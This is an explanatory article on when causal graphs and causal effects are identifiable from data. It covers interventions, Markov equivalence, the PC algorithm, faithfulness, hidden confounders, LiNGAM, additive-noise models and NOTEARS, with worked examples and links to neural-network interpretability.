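# Identifiability of causal graphs and its relevance to interpretability

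## Causal graphs, interventions and what identifiability means

A causal graph is a diagram in which the nodes are variables, an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. Scientists use causal graphs to predict what will happen when someone acts on a system, which correlations alone do not determine. The data seldom come with the graph, and several graphs often fit the same data equally well. A graph is identifiable when it is the only one consistent with the data and the assumptions one is willing to make.

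Interpretability researchers, who study how trained neural networks produce their outputs, have borrowed much of this vocabulary. They say that certain components cause a behaviour, and they test such claims by changing the inside of a network and observing what happens. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should also consider identifiability by asking, for each claim about a network, which rival claims the same evidence would support.

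### A small structural causal model

A causal graph has arrows but no quantities. A structural causal model adds them: for each variable, a function that computes it from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from a noise term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, work with a model of diet, body mass index (BMI) and cholesterol. Each variable is 0 or 1, and 1 can stand for a rich diet, a high BMI and high cholesterol. The equations are:

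- Diet: D = N₁
- BMI: B = D ⊕ N₂
- Cholesterol: C = D ⊕ N₃

The sign ⊕ means "exclusive or", so a noise term equal to 1 flips the value that the diet would otherwise produce. The noise terms are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. Therefore 20% of the population eats the rich diet. Of these people, 70% have high cholesterol, compared with 30% of everyone else.

The graph of this model is B ← D → C. Leaving out an arrow between BMI and cholesterol is a substantive assumption. Park and Lee (2026) explain in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that an arrow only allows for an influence, which might be nil, while a missing arrow rules one out. In the limiting case, which Pearl (2018) gives in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, a three-variable graph with an arrow between every pair has no testable implications,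 so no data could count for or against it.

Since each variable depends only on its parents and its own noise, the joint distribution splits into one factor per variable:

P(d, b, c) = P(d) · P(b | d) · P(c | d)

### What do(X = x) does to the equations

An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the equations, this means striking out the line for X and writing the constant x in its place. Every other line stays as it was. Under do(B = 1), the second equation above becomes B = 1, and diet and cholesterol go on exactly as before. In the distribution, the factor for BMI drops out:

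P(d, c | do(B = 1)) = P(d) · P(c | d)

The same method works for any causal graph. The distribution after an intervention is the product of the factors P(vᵢ | parents of vᵢ) for all the variables that nobody has set, with the set variables held at their new values. This is the truncated factorisation, also called the "manipulated density formula" or "g-formula" (Perković, 2019, *Identifying causal effects in maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graphs*). *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines a graph as causal if this formula gives the correct distribution for every intervention.

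Among people with a high BMI, 41% have high cholesterol, compared with 36% of everyone else, because diet affects both BMI and cholesterol. But intervening on BMI has no effect on cholesterol in this model. The rate of high cholesterol is 38% under both do(B = 1) and do(B = 0), the same as in the whole population.

The difference can be large enough to reverse a decision. In a clinic that Park and Lee describe, doctors give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment 1 to everyone else. Recovery also depends on age, which is scaled to run from 0 to 1. A patient recovers on treatment 0 if younger than 0.4, and on treatment 1 if younger than some lower cut-off, say 0.3. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 do. Yet treatment 0 would cure 40% of patients if everyone received it, and treatment 1 would cure 30%. An analyst who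 relied on the recorded recovery rates would pick the worse treatment.

The most drastic kind of intervention, a do-intervention, sets a variable to a constant. In *Causal Structure Learning*, Squires and Uhler (2022) contrast it with "soft" interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes without necessarily removing that dependence. In their example, a genetic edit that makes a mouse about ten grams lighter is soft, since the mouse's weight still depends on its parents' weights, whereas an edit that fixes its weight at exactly 15 grams is a do-intervention.

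### Identifiability, for a graph and for a single question

The term "identifiability" comes from statistics and economics. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, trace it to Koopmans in 1949, who wanted to separate problems caused by small samples from limits on what can be inferred "even from an infinite number of observations". In the usual definition, each value of a parameter θ gives a distribution P_θ, and θ is identifiable if different values always give different distributions.

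Identifiability can fail in a regression where two predictors always take the same value. The outcome then depends on the two coefficients only through their sum, so more data would not help distinguish coefficients of 1 and 3 from coefficients of 2 and 2. The sum is still identifiable. Basse and Bojinov's general definition covers such cases, so one can ask whether any single feature of a model is identifiable without first having to identify the rest.

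Identifiability is defined for causal graphs much as it is for parameters. A graph is identifiable from a given kind of data, under given assumptions, if any two structural causal models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data distribution also have the same graph.

For a single causal question, identifiability is best defined using equivalence classes. An equivalence class is a set of graphs, models or explanations that the available evidence cannot distinguish. Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, group together all the processes that yield the same observational distribution. They call a causal quantity identifiable if, within each group, it has the same value for every process, even if the processes differ in other ways.

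So a question can be identifiable when the graph is not, and the diet example shows how. Suppose an analyst knows that diet influences cholesterol and not the reverse, but does not know whether diet drives BMI or heavier people choose a different diet. Two graphs are left, B ← D → C and B → D → C. They imply the same conditional independence (BMI tells you nothing more about cholesterol once you know the diet), which makes them Markov equivalent, and observational data alone will not choose between them. The truncated factorisation gives these answers under each:

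| Question | If diet drives BMI | If BMI drives diet |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of high cholesterol if everyone eats the rich diet | 70% | 70% |
| Rate of high cholesterol if everyone has a high BMI | 38% | 41% |
| Rate of high cholesterol if everyone has a low BMI | 38% | 36% |

The effect of diet on cholesterol is identifiable, since it is P(c | d) in both graphs. The effect of BMI is either zero or about five percentage points, and we cannot determine which from any amount of this kind of data.

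Guo and Perković (2020), in *Minimal Enumeration of All Possible Total Effects in a Markov Equivalence Class*, state the general rule for systems with no unmeasured variables. The effect of A on Y is identifiable exactly when every path along which A might influence Y, given the known arrows, starts with an arrow of known direction. The path from diet to cholesterol meets this condition, but the path from BMI does not. When an effect is not identifiable, one can still list its possible values, and there may be far fewer of these than there are graphs. In one of their examples, seven graphs yield only three distinct effects. This helps because the classes can be very large. If ten variables are all directly connected and the data determine none of the directions, the class contains 10!, or about 3.6 million, graphs.

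When the graph is fully known and all its variables are measured, every effect is identifiable if positivity also holds. Stith and colleagues list this condition, which requires every treatment to have some chance of occurring for every kind of patient. In the clinic, recording each patient's age would not be enough, because the factorisation requires a recovery rate for patients in the oldest fifth who received treatment 1, and there were no such patients. An identifiable quantity may also be hard or impossible to estimate. *What can be estimated?* (2019) argues that estimation, even in principle, requires restrictions on the functions in a causal model that identifiability results do not need.

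### Three levels of causal questions

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if we act), and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case had something been different). The everyday examples below are Pearl's. Joshi and colleagues apply the same levels to a language model that refuses harmful requests. Their variables are the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer.

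| Level | Everyday question | Question about a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom tell me about a disease? | Do certain activations go along with refusal? |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? | Does setting those activations change how often the model refuses? |
| Counterfactual | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? | On this one prompt, where the model complied, what change of activations would have made it refuse? |

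Pearl's rule is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. In the diet example, observational data gave the effect of an intervention only because the analyst also assumed the arrows, which supplied the higher-level information.

The second level does not determine the third either, because even complete knowledge of the graph and of all ordinary experiments can leave a counterfactual question open. For example, would a person who has high cholesterol on the rich diet also have had it on the other diet? In the model above the answer is no, because the noise term N₃ must have been 0, so with D = 0 the equation gives C = 0. But suppose instead that one random draw decides a person's cholesterol on the rich diet (high with probability 0.7), and a second, independent draw decides it on the other diet (high with probability 0.3). The graph and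 the results of every observational study and randomised trial stay the same, but the person would now have had high cholesterol on the other diet with probability 0.3.

Yang and Bareinboim refine Pearl's boundary by showing that experiments can measure some counterfactual quantities, such as the effect of a diet on those who would naturally have followed a different one. No randomised experiment can measure quantities that depend, as here, on one person's outcome under both diets at once.

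### Three graphs that share a name

In interpretability, "the causal graph" can mean any of three things. Suppose a hospital trains a neural network to predict whether a patient has a certain disease, given the recorded severity of their cough.

The data-generating graph describes the process in the world that produced the hospital's records. Here it is disease → cough, so a syrup that stops the cough does not affect the disease.

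The computational graph is the graph of operations by which the trained network turns its input into an output. In this example it is recorded cough → hidden units → predicted disease. The disease causes the cough, while the network computes the predicted disease from the recorded cough. These directions are compatible because the disease and the predicted disease are different variables. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) notes that a prediction is always an effect of the inputs, whereas the true label may be one of their causes. Editing the recorded cough changes the prediction but not the patient's illness.

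The high-level explanation is a small algorithm or graph, in terms a person understands, proposed as a description of the network. One candidate is recorded cough → "is it above a threshold?" → predicted disease. *Position* (Karimi, 2026), a paper on causality in explainable AI, explains that people want such descriptions because a person can't follow billions of nodes, even though tracing cause and effect through a network's own operations can be exact. A high-level explanation is a claim about the network and may be false. The usual test is whether interventions on the explanation match corresponding interventions on the network, a relation known as causal abstraction.

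Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable network and a faithful explanation of it do not together show how the world works, however reliable and faithful they are. Reliability measures how well the network's predictions match outcomes in the world, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the network. Neither measures whether the network works the way the world does. The cough example supports their argument. A perfectly faithful account of a perfectly accurate predictor would still have an arrow running from cough to predicted disease, and a doctor who read that arrow as a fact about patients would have cause and effect backwards.

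Whether the graph is identifiable therefore depends on which graph is meant. The data-generating graph has to be inferred from data about patients, and Richens and Everitt note, for a classifier whose labels cause its features, that the direction of the arrow cannot in general be determined from the joint distribution. The engineers who built the network can read the computational graph directly from it. They can also run any experiment they like on the network to test a high-level explanation, but several explanations may still pass every test.

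## What observational data can and cannot determine

A data-generating graph shows up in observational data mainly through independences. Some variables are unrelated, and others become unrelated once a third is known. Enough data can distinguish graphs that imply different independences, but distinguishing graphs that imply the same ones requires further assumptions about the functions or the noise.

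### Chains, forks and colliders

The link between graph and data is the Markov condition: given its parents, each variable is independent of every other variable that it does not influence, directly or indirectly. This is equivalent to the factorisation above, with one factor per variable, and it holds in any structural causal model whose noise terms are independent. With three variables and two arrows there are three cases:

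- Chain, A → B → C: A and C are dependent, but independent given B.
- Fork, A ← B → C: again, A and C are dependent, but independent given B.
- Collider, A → B ← C: A and C are independent, but dependent given B.

A collider is a common effect of two variables. Unlike in a chain or a fork, looking only at cases where the common effect occurred makes its independent causes dependent. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, a sprinkler runs on a random half of days, and a garden path is wet whenever either has happened. Rain and the sprinkler are independent across all days, but not among the days when the path is wet. On those days, if the sprinkler was off, it must have rained, and if the sprinkler was on, the chance of rain is still 30%.

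For larger graphs the rule is d-separation. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. A set S of known variables blocks a path if S contains the middle variable of a chain or fork on it, or if the path has a collider and S contains neither that collider nor anything downstream of it. If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and the Markov condition then implies that they are independent given S.

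Squires and Uhler illustrate this with a family of mice. A genetic modification affects the weights of a father and a mother, the parents' weights affect their offspring's weight, and the offspring's weight affects the grandchild's. The parents' weights are dependent because both reflect the modification. They become independent once we know whether the parents were modified. If we also learn the weight of the offspring, or even of the grandchild, the parents' weights become dependent again.

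### Which graphs are Markov equivalent

The chain and the fork imply the same independence, so they are Markov equivalent, but the collider is not equivalent to either. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) showed that two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures. The skeleton is the graph with its arrowheads erased, and a v-structure is a collider A → B ← C with no arrow between A and C.

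One half of the proof shows that the separations determine both the skeleton and the v-structures. If an arrow joins two variables, no set separates them, because the arrow is a path with no middle variable to block. If no arrow joins them, the set of both variables' parents separates them, so the separations determine the skeleton. Now suppose that B is joined to both A and C, which are not joined to each other. Every set that separates A from C must contain B if B is the middle of a chain or fork, and must exclude B if B is a collider, so the separations also determine the v-structures.

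For the converse, Verma and Pearl show by induction that if two graphs share a skeleton and v-structures, every unblocked path in one has a matching unblocked path in the other. Colliders with joined parents don't matter here, because no conditioning set separates those parents.

Squires and Uhler explain that equivalent graphs can generate exactly the same set of distributions if the distributions are unrestricted, all discrete, or all linear with Gaussian noise. In these cases, features of the data other than independences cannot distinguish the graphs either. Other assumptions can make them distinguishable, for example that the model is linear with non-Gaussian noise.

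With three labelled variables one can count everything by hand:

| Arrows | Graphs | Equivalence classes | Graphs alone in their class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Three | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 11 | 4 |

Independences identify only four of the 25 three-variable graphs: the empty one and the three colliders. The proportion is lower in larger systems. For ten variables, Squires and Uhler report 0.27 classes per graph, and 28% of the classes contain a single graph, so about one graph in thirteen is identifiable.

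A partly directed graph, usually called the essential graph or CPDAG, represents a whole class. It has the skeleton that all the members share, with an arrow where an edge has the same direction in every member and a plain line where the direction varies. For the diet example it is BMI – diet – cholesterol. Each way of directing the plain lines that creates neither a new v-structure nor a cycle gives one member of the class. The diet example has three members, and the analyst could narrow them to two only by already knowing that diet influences cholesterol.

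### The two-variable case in numbers

Hauser and Bühlmann (2011) point out in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* that observational data on two variables distinguish only two classes, one where the variables are independent and one where they are dependent. Let X be standard normal, and let Y = 0.8X + N, where N is Gaussian noise independent of X with variance 0.36. Then Y has variance 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its covariance with X is 0.8. In the reverse model, Y is standard normal and X = 0.8Y + M, where M is Gaussian noise independent of Y with variance 0.36. Both variances are again 1 and the covariance is 0.8. A Gaussian distribution is determined by its means, variances and covariances, so the two models have the same joint distribution.

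| Quantity | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of Y among cases where X happens to be 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Mean of Y under do(X = 1) | 0.8 | 0 |
| Mean of X under do(Y = 1) | 0 | 0.8 |

The first row is all that observational data can supply, and it fits both models. One experiment on X would settle the matter.

### The PC algorithm on four variables

Adding variables can help, because a third or fourth variable may create a v-structure. The best-known method that uses this is the PC algorithm of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines. It tests for independences, removes edges accordingly, and then orients the remaining edges where it can.

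Return to the garden path and add a fourth variable, whether someone slips. The true graph is rain → wet path ← sprinkler, with a further arrow wet path → slip. Suppose also that the path sometimes dries early or gets wet for some other reason, so that rain and sprinkler no longer fully determine its state. This graph is the "canonical case" in Zhang and Spirtes (2003), *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*. With unlimited data, PC proceeds as follows:

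1. Draw a line between every pair of variables, six in all.
2. Test each pair on its own. Rain and sprinkler are independent, so remove their line and record that the empty set separated them.
3. Test each remaining pair given one other variable. Rain and slip are independent given the wet path, and so are sprinkler and slip. Remove both lines and record the wet path as the separator.
4. Test the remaining pairs given two other variables. All stay dependent, so three lines are left, each joining the wet path to one of the other variables.
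5. Look for colliders among the triples whose ends are not joined. Rain and sprinkler were separated without the wet path, so it must be a collider between them: rain → wet path ← sprinkler. The other two pairs were separated by the wet path, so it is not a collider between rain and slip, or between sprinkler and slip.
6. Direct any other line that has only one possible direction left. An arrow from slip to wet path would make the path a collider between rain and slip, which step 5 ruled out. The arrow must therefore run from wet path to slip.

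Every line now has a direction, so this graph is the only one in its equivalence class. Someone who had recorded only the path and the slips would still have the two-variable problem. The data on rain and the sprinkler let us determine the direction of the arrow between the path and the slips, even though neither rain nor the sprinkler is an endpoint of that arrow.

The number of tests can be a serious obstacle. *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* (Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) proves that any constraint-based method needs at least 2ˢ − s − 1 tests if the essential graph contains s variables that are all joined to one another by plain lines. For s = 20 that is over a million. To confirm that two variables in such a group are joined, the method has to test every set that might separate them, because if it skips one, some other equivalence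 class still fits the results. The paper's algorithm comes close to this bound, whereas PC's worst case grows exponentially with the number of neighbours of the best-connected variable, which can be much larger than s.

The main alternative is score-based search, which gives each graph a score that rewards fit to the data and penalises extra parameters, then looks for the best-scoring graph. Finding that graph is NP-hard in general, so Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) moves from one equivalence class to a neighbouring one as long as the score improves. With unlimited data and under suitable assumptions, it still arrives at the right class, but it can't choose between the graphs in that class because they fit the data equally well. Squires and Uhler report that in simulations with limited data, score-based and hybrid methods tend to do better than purely test-based ones.

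### When effects cancel

The PC algorithm treats every independence as evidence of a missing arrow. This inference relies on faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from a separation in the graph. The Markov condition guarantees only the converse, that separation in the graph produces independence in the data.

It can fail when effects cancel. Suppose that training improves an athlete's performance directly but also causes fatigue, which harms it:

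- Fatigue = 2 × training + noise
- Performance = 0.6 × training − 0.3 × fatigue + noise

The direct effect of training is 0.6 and the indirect effect is 2 × (−0.3) = −0.6, so the total effect is zero and training is uncorrelated with performance. With Gaussian noise, the two are also independent, even though training affects performance both directly and through fatigue. If training and both noise terms have variance 1, the covariance between fatigue and performance is −0.3, and no other marginal or conditional independence holds.

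PC therefore removes the line between training and performance. Since no conditioning was needed to separate them, it makes fatigue a collider: training → fatigue ← performance. This graph omits the true arrow from training to performance and reverses the one from fatigue to performance. A coach who relied on it would conclude that reducing fatigue doesn't improve performance, when each unit of reduction would raise performance by 0.3. More data would only strengthen the evidence for the wrong graph. Score-based search doesn't help either, because the wrong graph can reproduce the distribution exactly with two arrows instead of three.

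The usual defence of faithfulness is that an exact cancellation has probability zero if the coefficients come from any continuous distribution. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, add that many statisticians implicitly assume faithfulness whenever they drop a variable from a causal study because its regression coefficient is small.

Faithfulness can also fail without any cancelling paths. Suppose X and Y are fair coin tosses, and Z is X ⊕ Y with the result flipped 10% of the time. Z is independent of each coin alone, but the two coins together predict it correctly 90% of the time. PC would delete both arrows into Z in its first round of tests. *Operationalising Weaker Faithfulness* (2026) uses noisy exclusive or to make this point, and explores weaker assumptions under which a three-way interaction can also support an arrow. The resulting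 methods recover some of the lost relationships, but they also add false arrows and become impractical for larger searches.

Exact determinism is another problem. If rain and sprinkler completely determined the state of the garden path, the path would add no information about slips beyond what those two provide, and PC would delete the true arrow from path to slip. This matters for trained networks because their activations are usually exact functions of the input.

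### Near-failures in finite samples

Even if exact cancellation never happens, a near-cancellation looks the same in a small enough sample. A test is pointwise consistent if, for each faithful distribution, its chance of a wrong answer goes to zero as the data grow. It is uniformly consistent if one sample size can keep that chance low for all faithful distributions at once, leaving aside effects very close to the value under test. Pointwise consistent tests exist, but Robins and colleagues proved that uniformly consistent tests do not when the order of the variables is unknown, even with no hidden variables.

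The proof uses the garden-path graph and a rival in which slipping affects the path, and rain and the sprinkler affect both. For certain parameter values, the rival produces exactly the same distribution as the true graph. Faithfulness excludes those values, but a tiny change to them makes the rival faithful, and for any sample size the change can be too small to detect. Yet the wet path affects slipping only in the true graph. The sample size needed to tell the graphs apart therefore depends on the unknown distribution, and no valid confidence interval for the effect is guaranteed to shrink towards the true value.

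This is a worst-case result, and one can reasonably object to judging a method by its worst case. Robins and colleagues discuss the Bayesian reply that, under a fixed, smooth prior, the troublesome distributions receive less weight as the sample grows. Whether this helps depends on how plausible near-cancellations and hidden causes were to begin with, which the data do not determine.

Zhang and Spirtes showed that a stronger assumption, "strong faithfulness", restores the uniform guarantee in the Gaussian case. It requires every partial correlation (the correlation between two variables after accounting for others) to exceed some threshold λ in size, unless the graph forces it to be zero. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) examines how often this assumption fails in linear models with arrow weights drawn uniformly between −1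 and 1. The table gives the share of ten-variable models that violate it. The second column comes from simulations of sparse random graphs, with two neighbours per variable on average, and the others follow from proven lower bounds.

| Threshold λ | Sparse random graphs | Tree, at least | Single ring, at least | Eight parallel routes, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | 61% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
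| 0.01 | About 90% | 9% | 37% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | About 70% | 1% | 4% | 64% |

Detecting a correlation of size λ takes on the order of 1/λ² observations, so the last row corresponds to roughly a million observations. The shape of the graph matters because effects can cancel only along two or more routes. A tree has only one route between any two variables, so near-failures come from weak arrows, and keeping all the weights well away from zero removes many of these near-failures. In the graph with eight parallel routes from one variable to another, strong effects can also cancel, and larger weights hardly help. PC doesn't test every partial correlation, but counting only the most relevant ones lowered the shares only slightly in random graphs.

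These percentages depend on the assumption that the weights are uniformly distributed, and nobody knows how the weights in a real system are distributed. They still undermine the argument from probability zero, because the regions close to the exact failures can fill most of the space of possible models even though the exact failures have zero volume.

One partial remedy is to assume a weaker condition than strong faithfulness, as Spirtes and Zhang (2014) do in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, but their estimator sometimes returns "undecidable". Pooling several datasets may also help. In the simulations of *Leveraging heterogeneity for identifiability* (2026), deliberate cancellations raised the error when the method learned a graph from one dataset, but made little difference when it learned from five or more datasets with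 different graphs.

### Hidden common causes

PC also assumes that every common cause of the measured variables is itself measured. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations of this assumption inevitable in the real world, where one can't measure everything. In the two-variable example, a hidden cause is a third possible explanation. Let L be standard normal, and let X and Y each equal 0.894 × L plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.2. X and Y still each have variance 1, and their covariance is still 0.8, but neither affects the other.

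Independence between two variables is more informative about causation than correlation is. If X comes before Y and the two are independent, faithfulness implies that X does not cause Y, even if hidden common causes are possible. Faithfulness excludes coincidences like one described by Robins and colleagues, in which a hidden common cause with effects of 0.9 and −0.8 on the two variables exactly cancels an effect of 0.72. If X and Y are correlated, data on these two variables alone cannot show whether X causes Y.

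Further measurements can sometimes reveal a hidden cause. Suppose that hot weather, which nobody recorded, raises both ice-cream sales and drownings. The price of ice cream affects sales, the number of lifeguards affects drownings, and neither depends on the weather or on the other. If sales caused drownings, price would be related to drownings, and if drownings caused sales, the number of lifeguards would be related to sales. Neither relationship exists. PC's rules would put an arrowhead at both ends of the line between sales and drownings, which an ordinary causal graph does not allow. Verma and Pearl interpret such a two-headed arrow as a hidden common cause.

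The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) extends PC in this way. In its output, an arrowhead at a variable means that the variable does not cause the one at the other end. On the garden-path data, FCI would rule out the wet path as a cause of the rain or the sprinkler, but it would leave open whether each of these wets the path or shares a hidden cause with it.

The arrow from wet path to slip still holds. If a hidden variable H affected both, the route rain → wet path ← H → slip would have a collider at the path, and conditioning on the path would make rain and slip dependent. But in the tests they were independent given the path. Verma and Pearl call the wet path a "genuine" cause in such a case, and rain only a "potential" one. So observational data can sometimes establish causation even when hidden variables are allowed, provided that faithfulness holds and the test results are correct.

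With finite data, neither condition can be relied on. Robins and colleagues proved that in linear Gaussian models where hidden common causes are possible, no test of one variable's effect on another is uniformly consistent, whatever else is measured. Uniformly consistent tests do exist for randomised experiments, at least for the binary variables Robins and colleagues consider, because randomising the cause removes every arrow into it.

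## Assumptions about functions and noise that fix the direction of arrows

Independences leave the direction of many arrows undetermined, and in the two-variable Gaussian example no amount of data could determine it. Restricting the form of the equations sometimes fixes the direction. Suppose each variable is a function of its parents plus independent noise. For most such systems, no equation of the same form fits the data with the arrow reversed, so only one direction remains possible.

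### A worked example with uniform noise

Let X and N be independent, each uniform on [−1, 1], and let Y = X + N. If we regress Y on X, the residual is Y − X = N, which spans [−1, 1] at every value of X because N is independent of X.

Now regress X on Y. Since X and N contribute equally to Y, the best prediction of X is Y/2, which leaves the residual X − Y/2:

| Value of Y | Possible values of X | Possible residuals |
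|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 only | 0 only |

Y can equal 2 only if X and N are both at their maximum, so the residual's range shrinks to a single value there, which means the residual depends on Y. Fitting a curve instead of a line wouldn't remove this dependence, because Y/2 is already the mean of X at each value of Y. Anyone who assumes additive, independent noise must therefore conclude that X causes Y.

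A correlation test would miss this, because the residual averages zero at every value of Y. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that least-squares residuals are uncorrelated with the predictor in either direction, so the test has to check for full independence.

### Linear models with non-Gaussian noise

Shimizu, Hoyer and colleagues (2006) proved in *A Linear Non-Gaussian Acyclic Model for Causal Discovery* that the whole graph and all its coefficients are identifiable, for any number of variables, under a model they called LiNGAM. The model assumes linear equations, no cycles, and independent noise terms that are all non-Gaussian. The independence assumption rules out hidden common causes.

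With two variables, a short calculation shows why. Let Y = bX + N with b ≠ 0. Regressing X on Y with slope c leaves the residual X − cY = (1 − bc)X − cN. Both Y and this residual are sums of X and N with nonzero weights. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, two such sums can be independent only if every variable appearing in both is Gaussian. So if either X or N is non-Gaussian, the linear model is not reversible.

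With more variables, the equations can be written as x = Bx + e, where B holds the coefficients and e the noise terms. Solving for x gives x = (I − B)⁻¹e, so the measured variables are a linear mixture of independent non-Gaussian sources. Independent component analysis (ICA) can separate these sources but cannot determine their order or scale. The assumption that the graph has no cycles determines both. In the uniform example, ICA would return multiples of X and of Y − X, without showing which source is the noise of which variable. The noise of Y must involve Y, so it is Y − X, and Y equals X plus that noise.

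LiNGAM does not need faithfulness. If the noise in the athlete example were non-Gaussian, LiNGAM would, with enough data, recover the arrow from training to performance that PC deleted.

### Nonlinear functions with additive noise

*Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (Hoyer, Janzing and colleagues, 2008) considers the model Y = f(X) + N, where f can be any smooth function and N is independent of X. In this model, the distribution of Y given X = x has the same shape for every x and is only shifted by f(x). A model of the same form in which Y causes X can fit only if the distribution of X given Y also has the same shape at every value of Y. When X and N are Gaussian, this condition holds for f(x) = x but not for f(x) = x + x³.

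Their theorem shows how special the reversible cases are. Let ξ and ν be the logarithms of the densities of X and of the noise, so that log p(x, y) = ξ(x) + ν(y − f(x)). If a reverse model X = g(Y) + M also fits, then log p(x, y) is a function of y plus a function of x − g(y). Differentiate this second form twice with respect to x, then once with respect to each variable, and divide the first result by the second. The answer is −1/g′(y), which does not depend on x. The same ratio computed from the first form must not depend on x either, which means that

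(ξ″ + ν″f′² − ν′f″) / (ν″f′)

has to stay constant as x varies with y fixed. Once f and the noise are given, this amounts to a third-order differential equation for ξ, whose solutions have at most three free constants. The possible distributions of X form an infinite-dimensional space, so nearly all of them rule out a reverse model.

The theorem assumes smooth densities that are positive everywhere. Hoyer and colleagues describe three kinds of exception to identifiability:

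- If X and the noise are both Gaussian, the model is reversible when f is linear, and only then.
- Let Y = −X + N, where X and N both have a Gumbel distribution (a skewed distribution often used for extremes). No linear reverse model fits, but X = log(1 + e^(−Y)) + M fits exactly.
- If X has gaps in its range and f is constant between the gaps, the nonlinearity falls where there are no data, and the joint distribution can be completely symmetric in X and Y.

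The Gumbel case shows that identifiability depends on which alternative models are allowed. LiNGAM finds the direction there only because it excludes nonlinear functions.

Hoyer and colleagues apply the idea by fitting a nonlinear regression in each direction and testing whether the residuals are independent of the predictor. For the Old Faithful geyser, the model in which an eruption's duration affects the wait for the next one passed (p = 0.5), while the reverse model failed (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹). When they paired each wait with the duration of the eruption after it, both models failed, so the method could not identify a direction. For 349 German weather stations, the test gave p = 0.017 for altitude causing temperature and p = 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ for temperature causing altitude. The correct direction has the higher p-value, but both models would fail at the 2% threshold used in the paper's simulations.

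### Gaussian noise with equal variances

Peters and Bühlmann (2012) proved in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* that even linear Gaussian models become identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance. Suppose X is pure noise with variance σ², and Y = bX + N, where N also has variance σ². Then Y has variance (1 + b²)σ², which is larger than X's. Under the reverse model, X would have the larger variance, so the two models can't produce the same distribution.

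For larger graphs, the proof assumes that two different graphs give the same distribution. There must then be two variables that are joined by opposite arrows in the two graphs but otherwise have the same parents. Holding those parents fixed reduces the problem to the earlier comparison of variances. Like LiNGAM, the result does not require faithfulness. In 100 simulations with an exact cancellation, Peters and Bühlmann's search always found the true graph, while PC and GES always returned the wrong equivalence class.

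The weakness of this assumption is that variances depend on units. In the earlier Gaussian example, X had variance 1 and the noise in Y had variance 0.36. If we divide Y by 0.6, both noise terms have variance 1 and the theorem gives X → Y. If we divide X by 0.6 instead, the reverse model has equal noise variances and the theorem gives Y → X. Peters and Bühlmann consider the assumption natural for variables from a similar domain, and their theorem extends to unequal variances with known ratios. Both versions still require knowing that the chosen units are the right ones.

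### NOTEARS and the order of the variances

Differences in variance also turned out to explain some impressive results for an algorithm whose designers had not set out to use them. NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the search through separate graphs with continuous optimisation. It looks for a matrix W of arrow weights that predicts each variable from the others with the least squared error, subject to

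Tr(exp(W ∘ W)) − d = 0

where d is the number of variables and W ∘ W is W with every entry squared. The left-hand side adds up the squared weights along all routes that return to their starting point. Squares can't cancel, so it is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles.

In simulations, NOTEARS came very close to the true graph, even when the noise was Gaussian with unequal variances and only the equivalence class was identifiable in theory. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) traced this to how researchers generate test data. Each variable's variance comes from its ancestors and its own noise, so variances tend to grow along the arrows. Minimizing squared error favors arrows in this direction, because with two variables the total error is smaller when the arrow points from the lower variance to the higher.

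Reisach and colleagues measured the pattern with "varsortability", the share of directed paths that run from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 0.5 is uninformative, and 1 means that sorting by variance recovers the causal order completely. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulated benchmarks. Their deliberately naive method, *sortnregress*, matched NOTEARS by sorting the variables by variance and regressing each on those before it.

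Standardising the data, so that every variable has variance 1, removed the advantage. *Sortnregress* did no better than a random ordering. NOTEARS, which had scored excellently, did far worse and recovered neither the true graph nor its equivalence class. With Gaussian noise, it could not be expected to recover the full graph, but it should still have recovered the equivalence class. On real protein-signalling data, varsortability was only 0.57.

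*The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* later tested twelve algorithms under eight violated assumptions. Its results fit this explanation because NOTEARS and related methods performed well in commonly used test conditions, except when the scale of the data changed.

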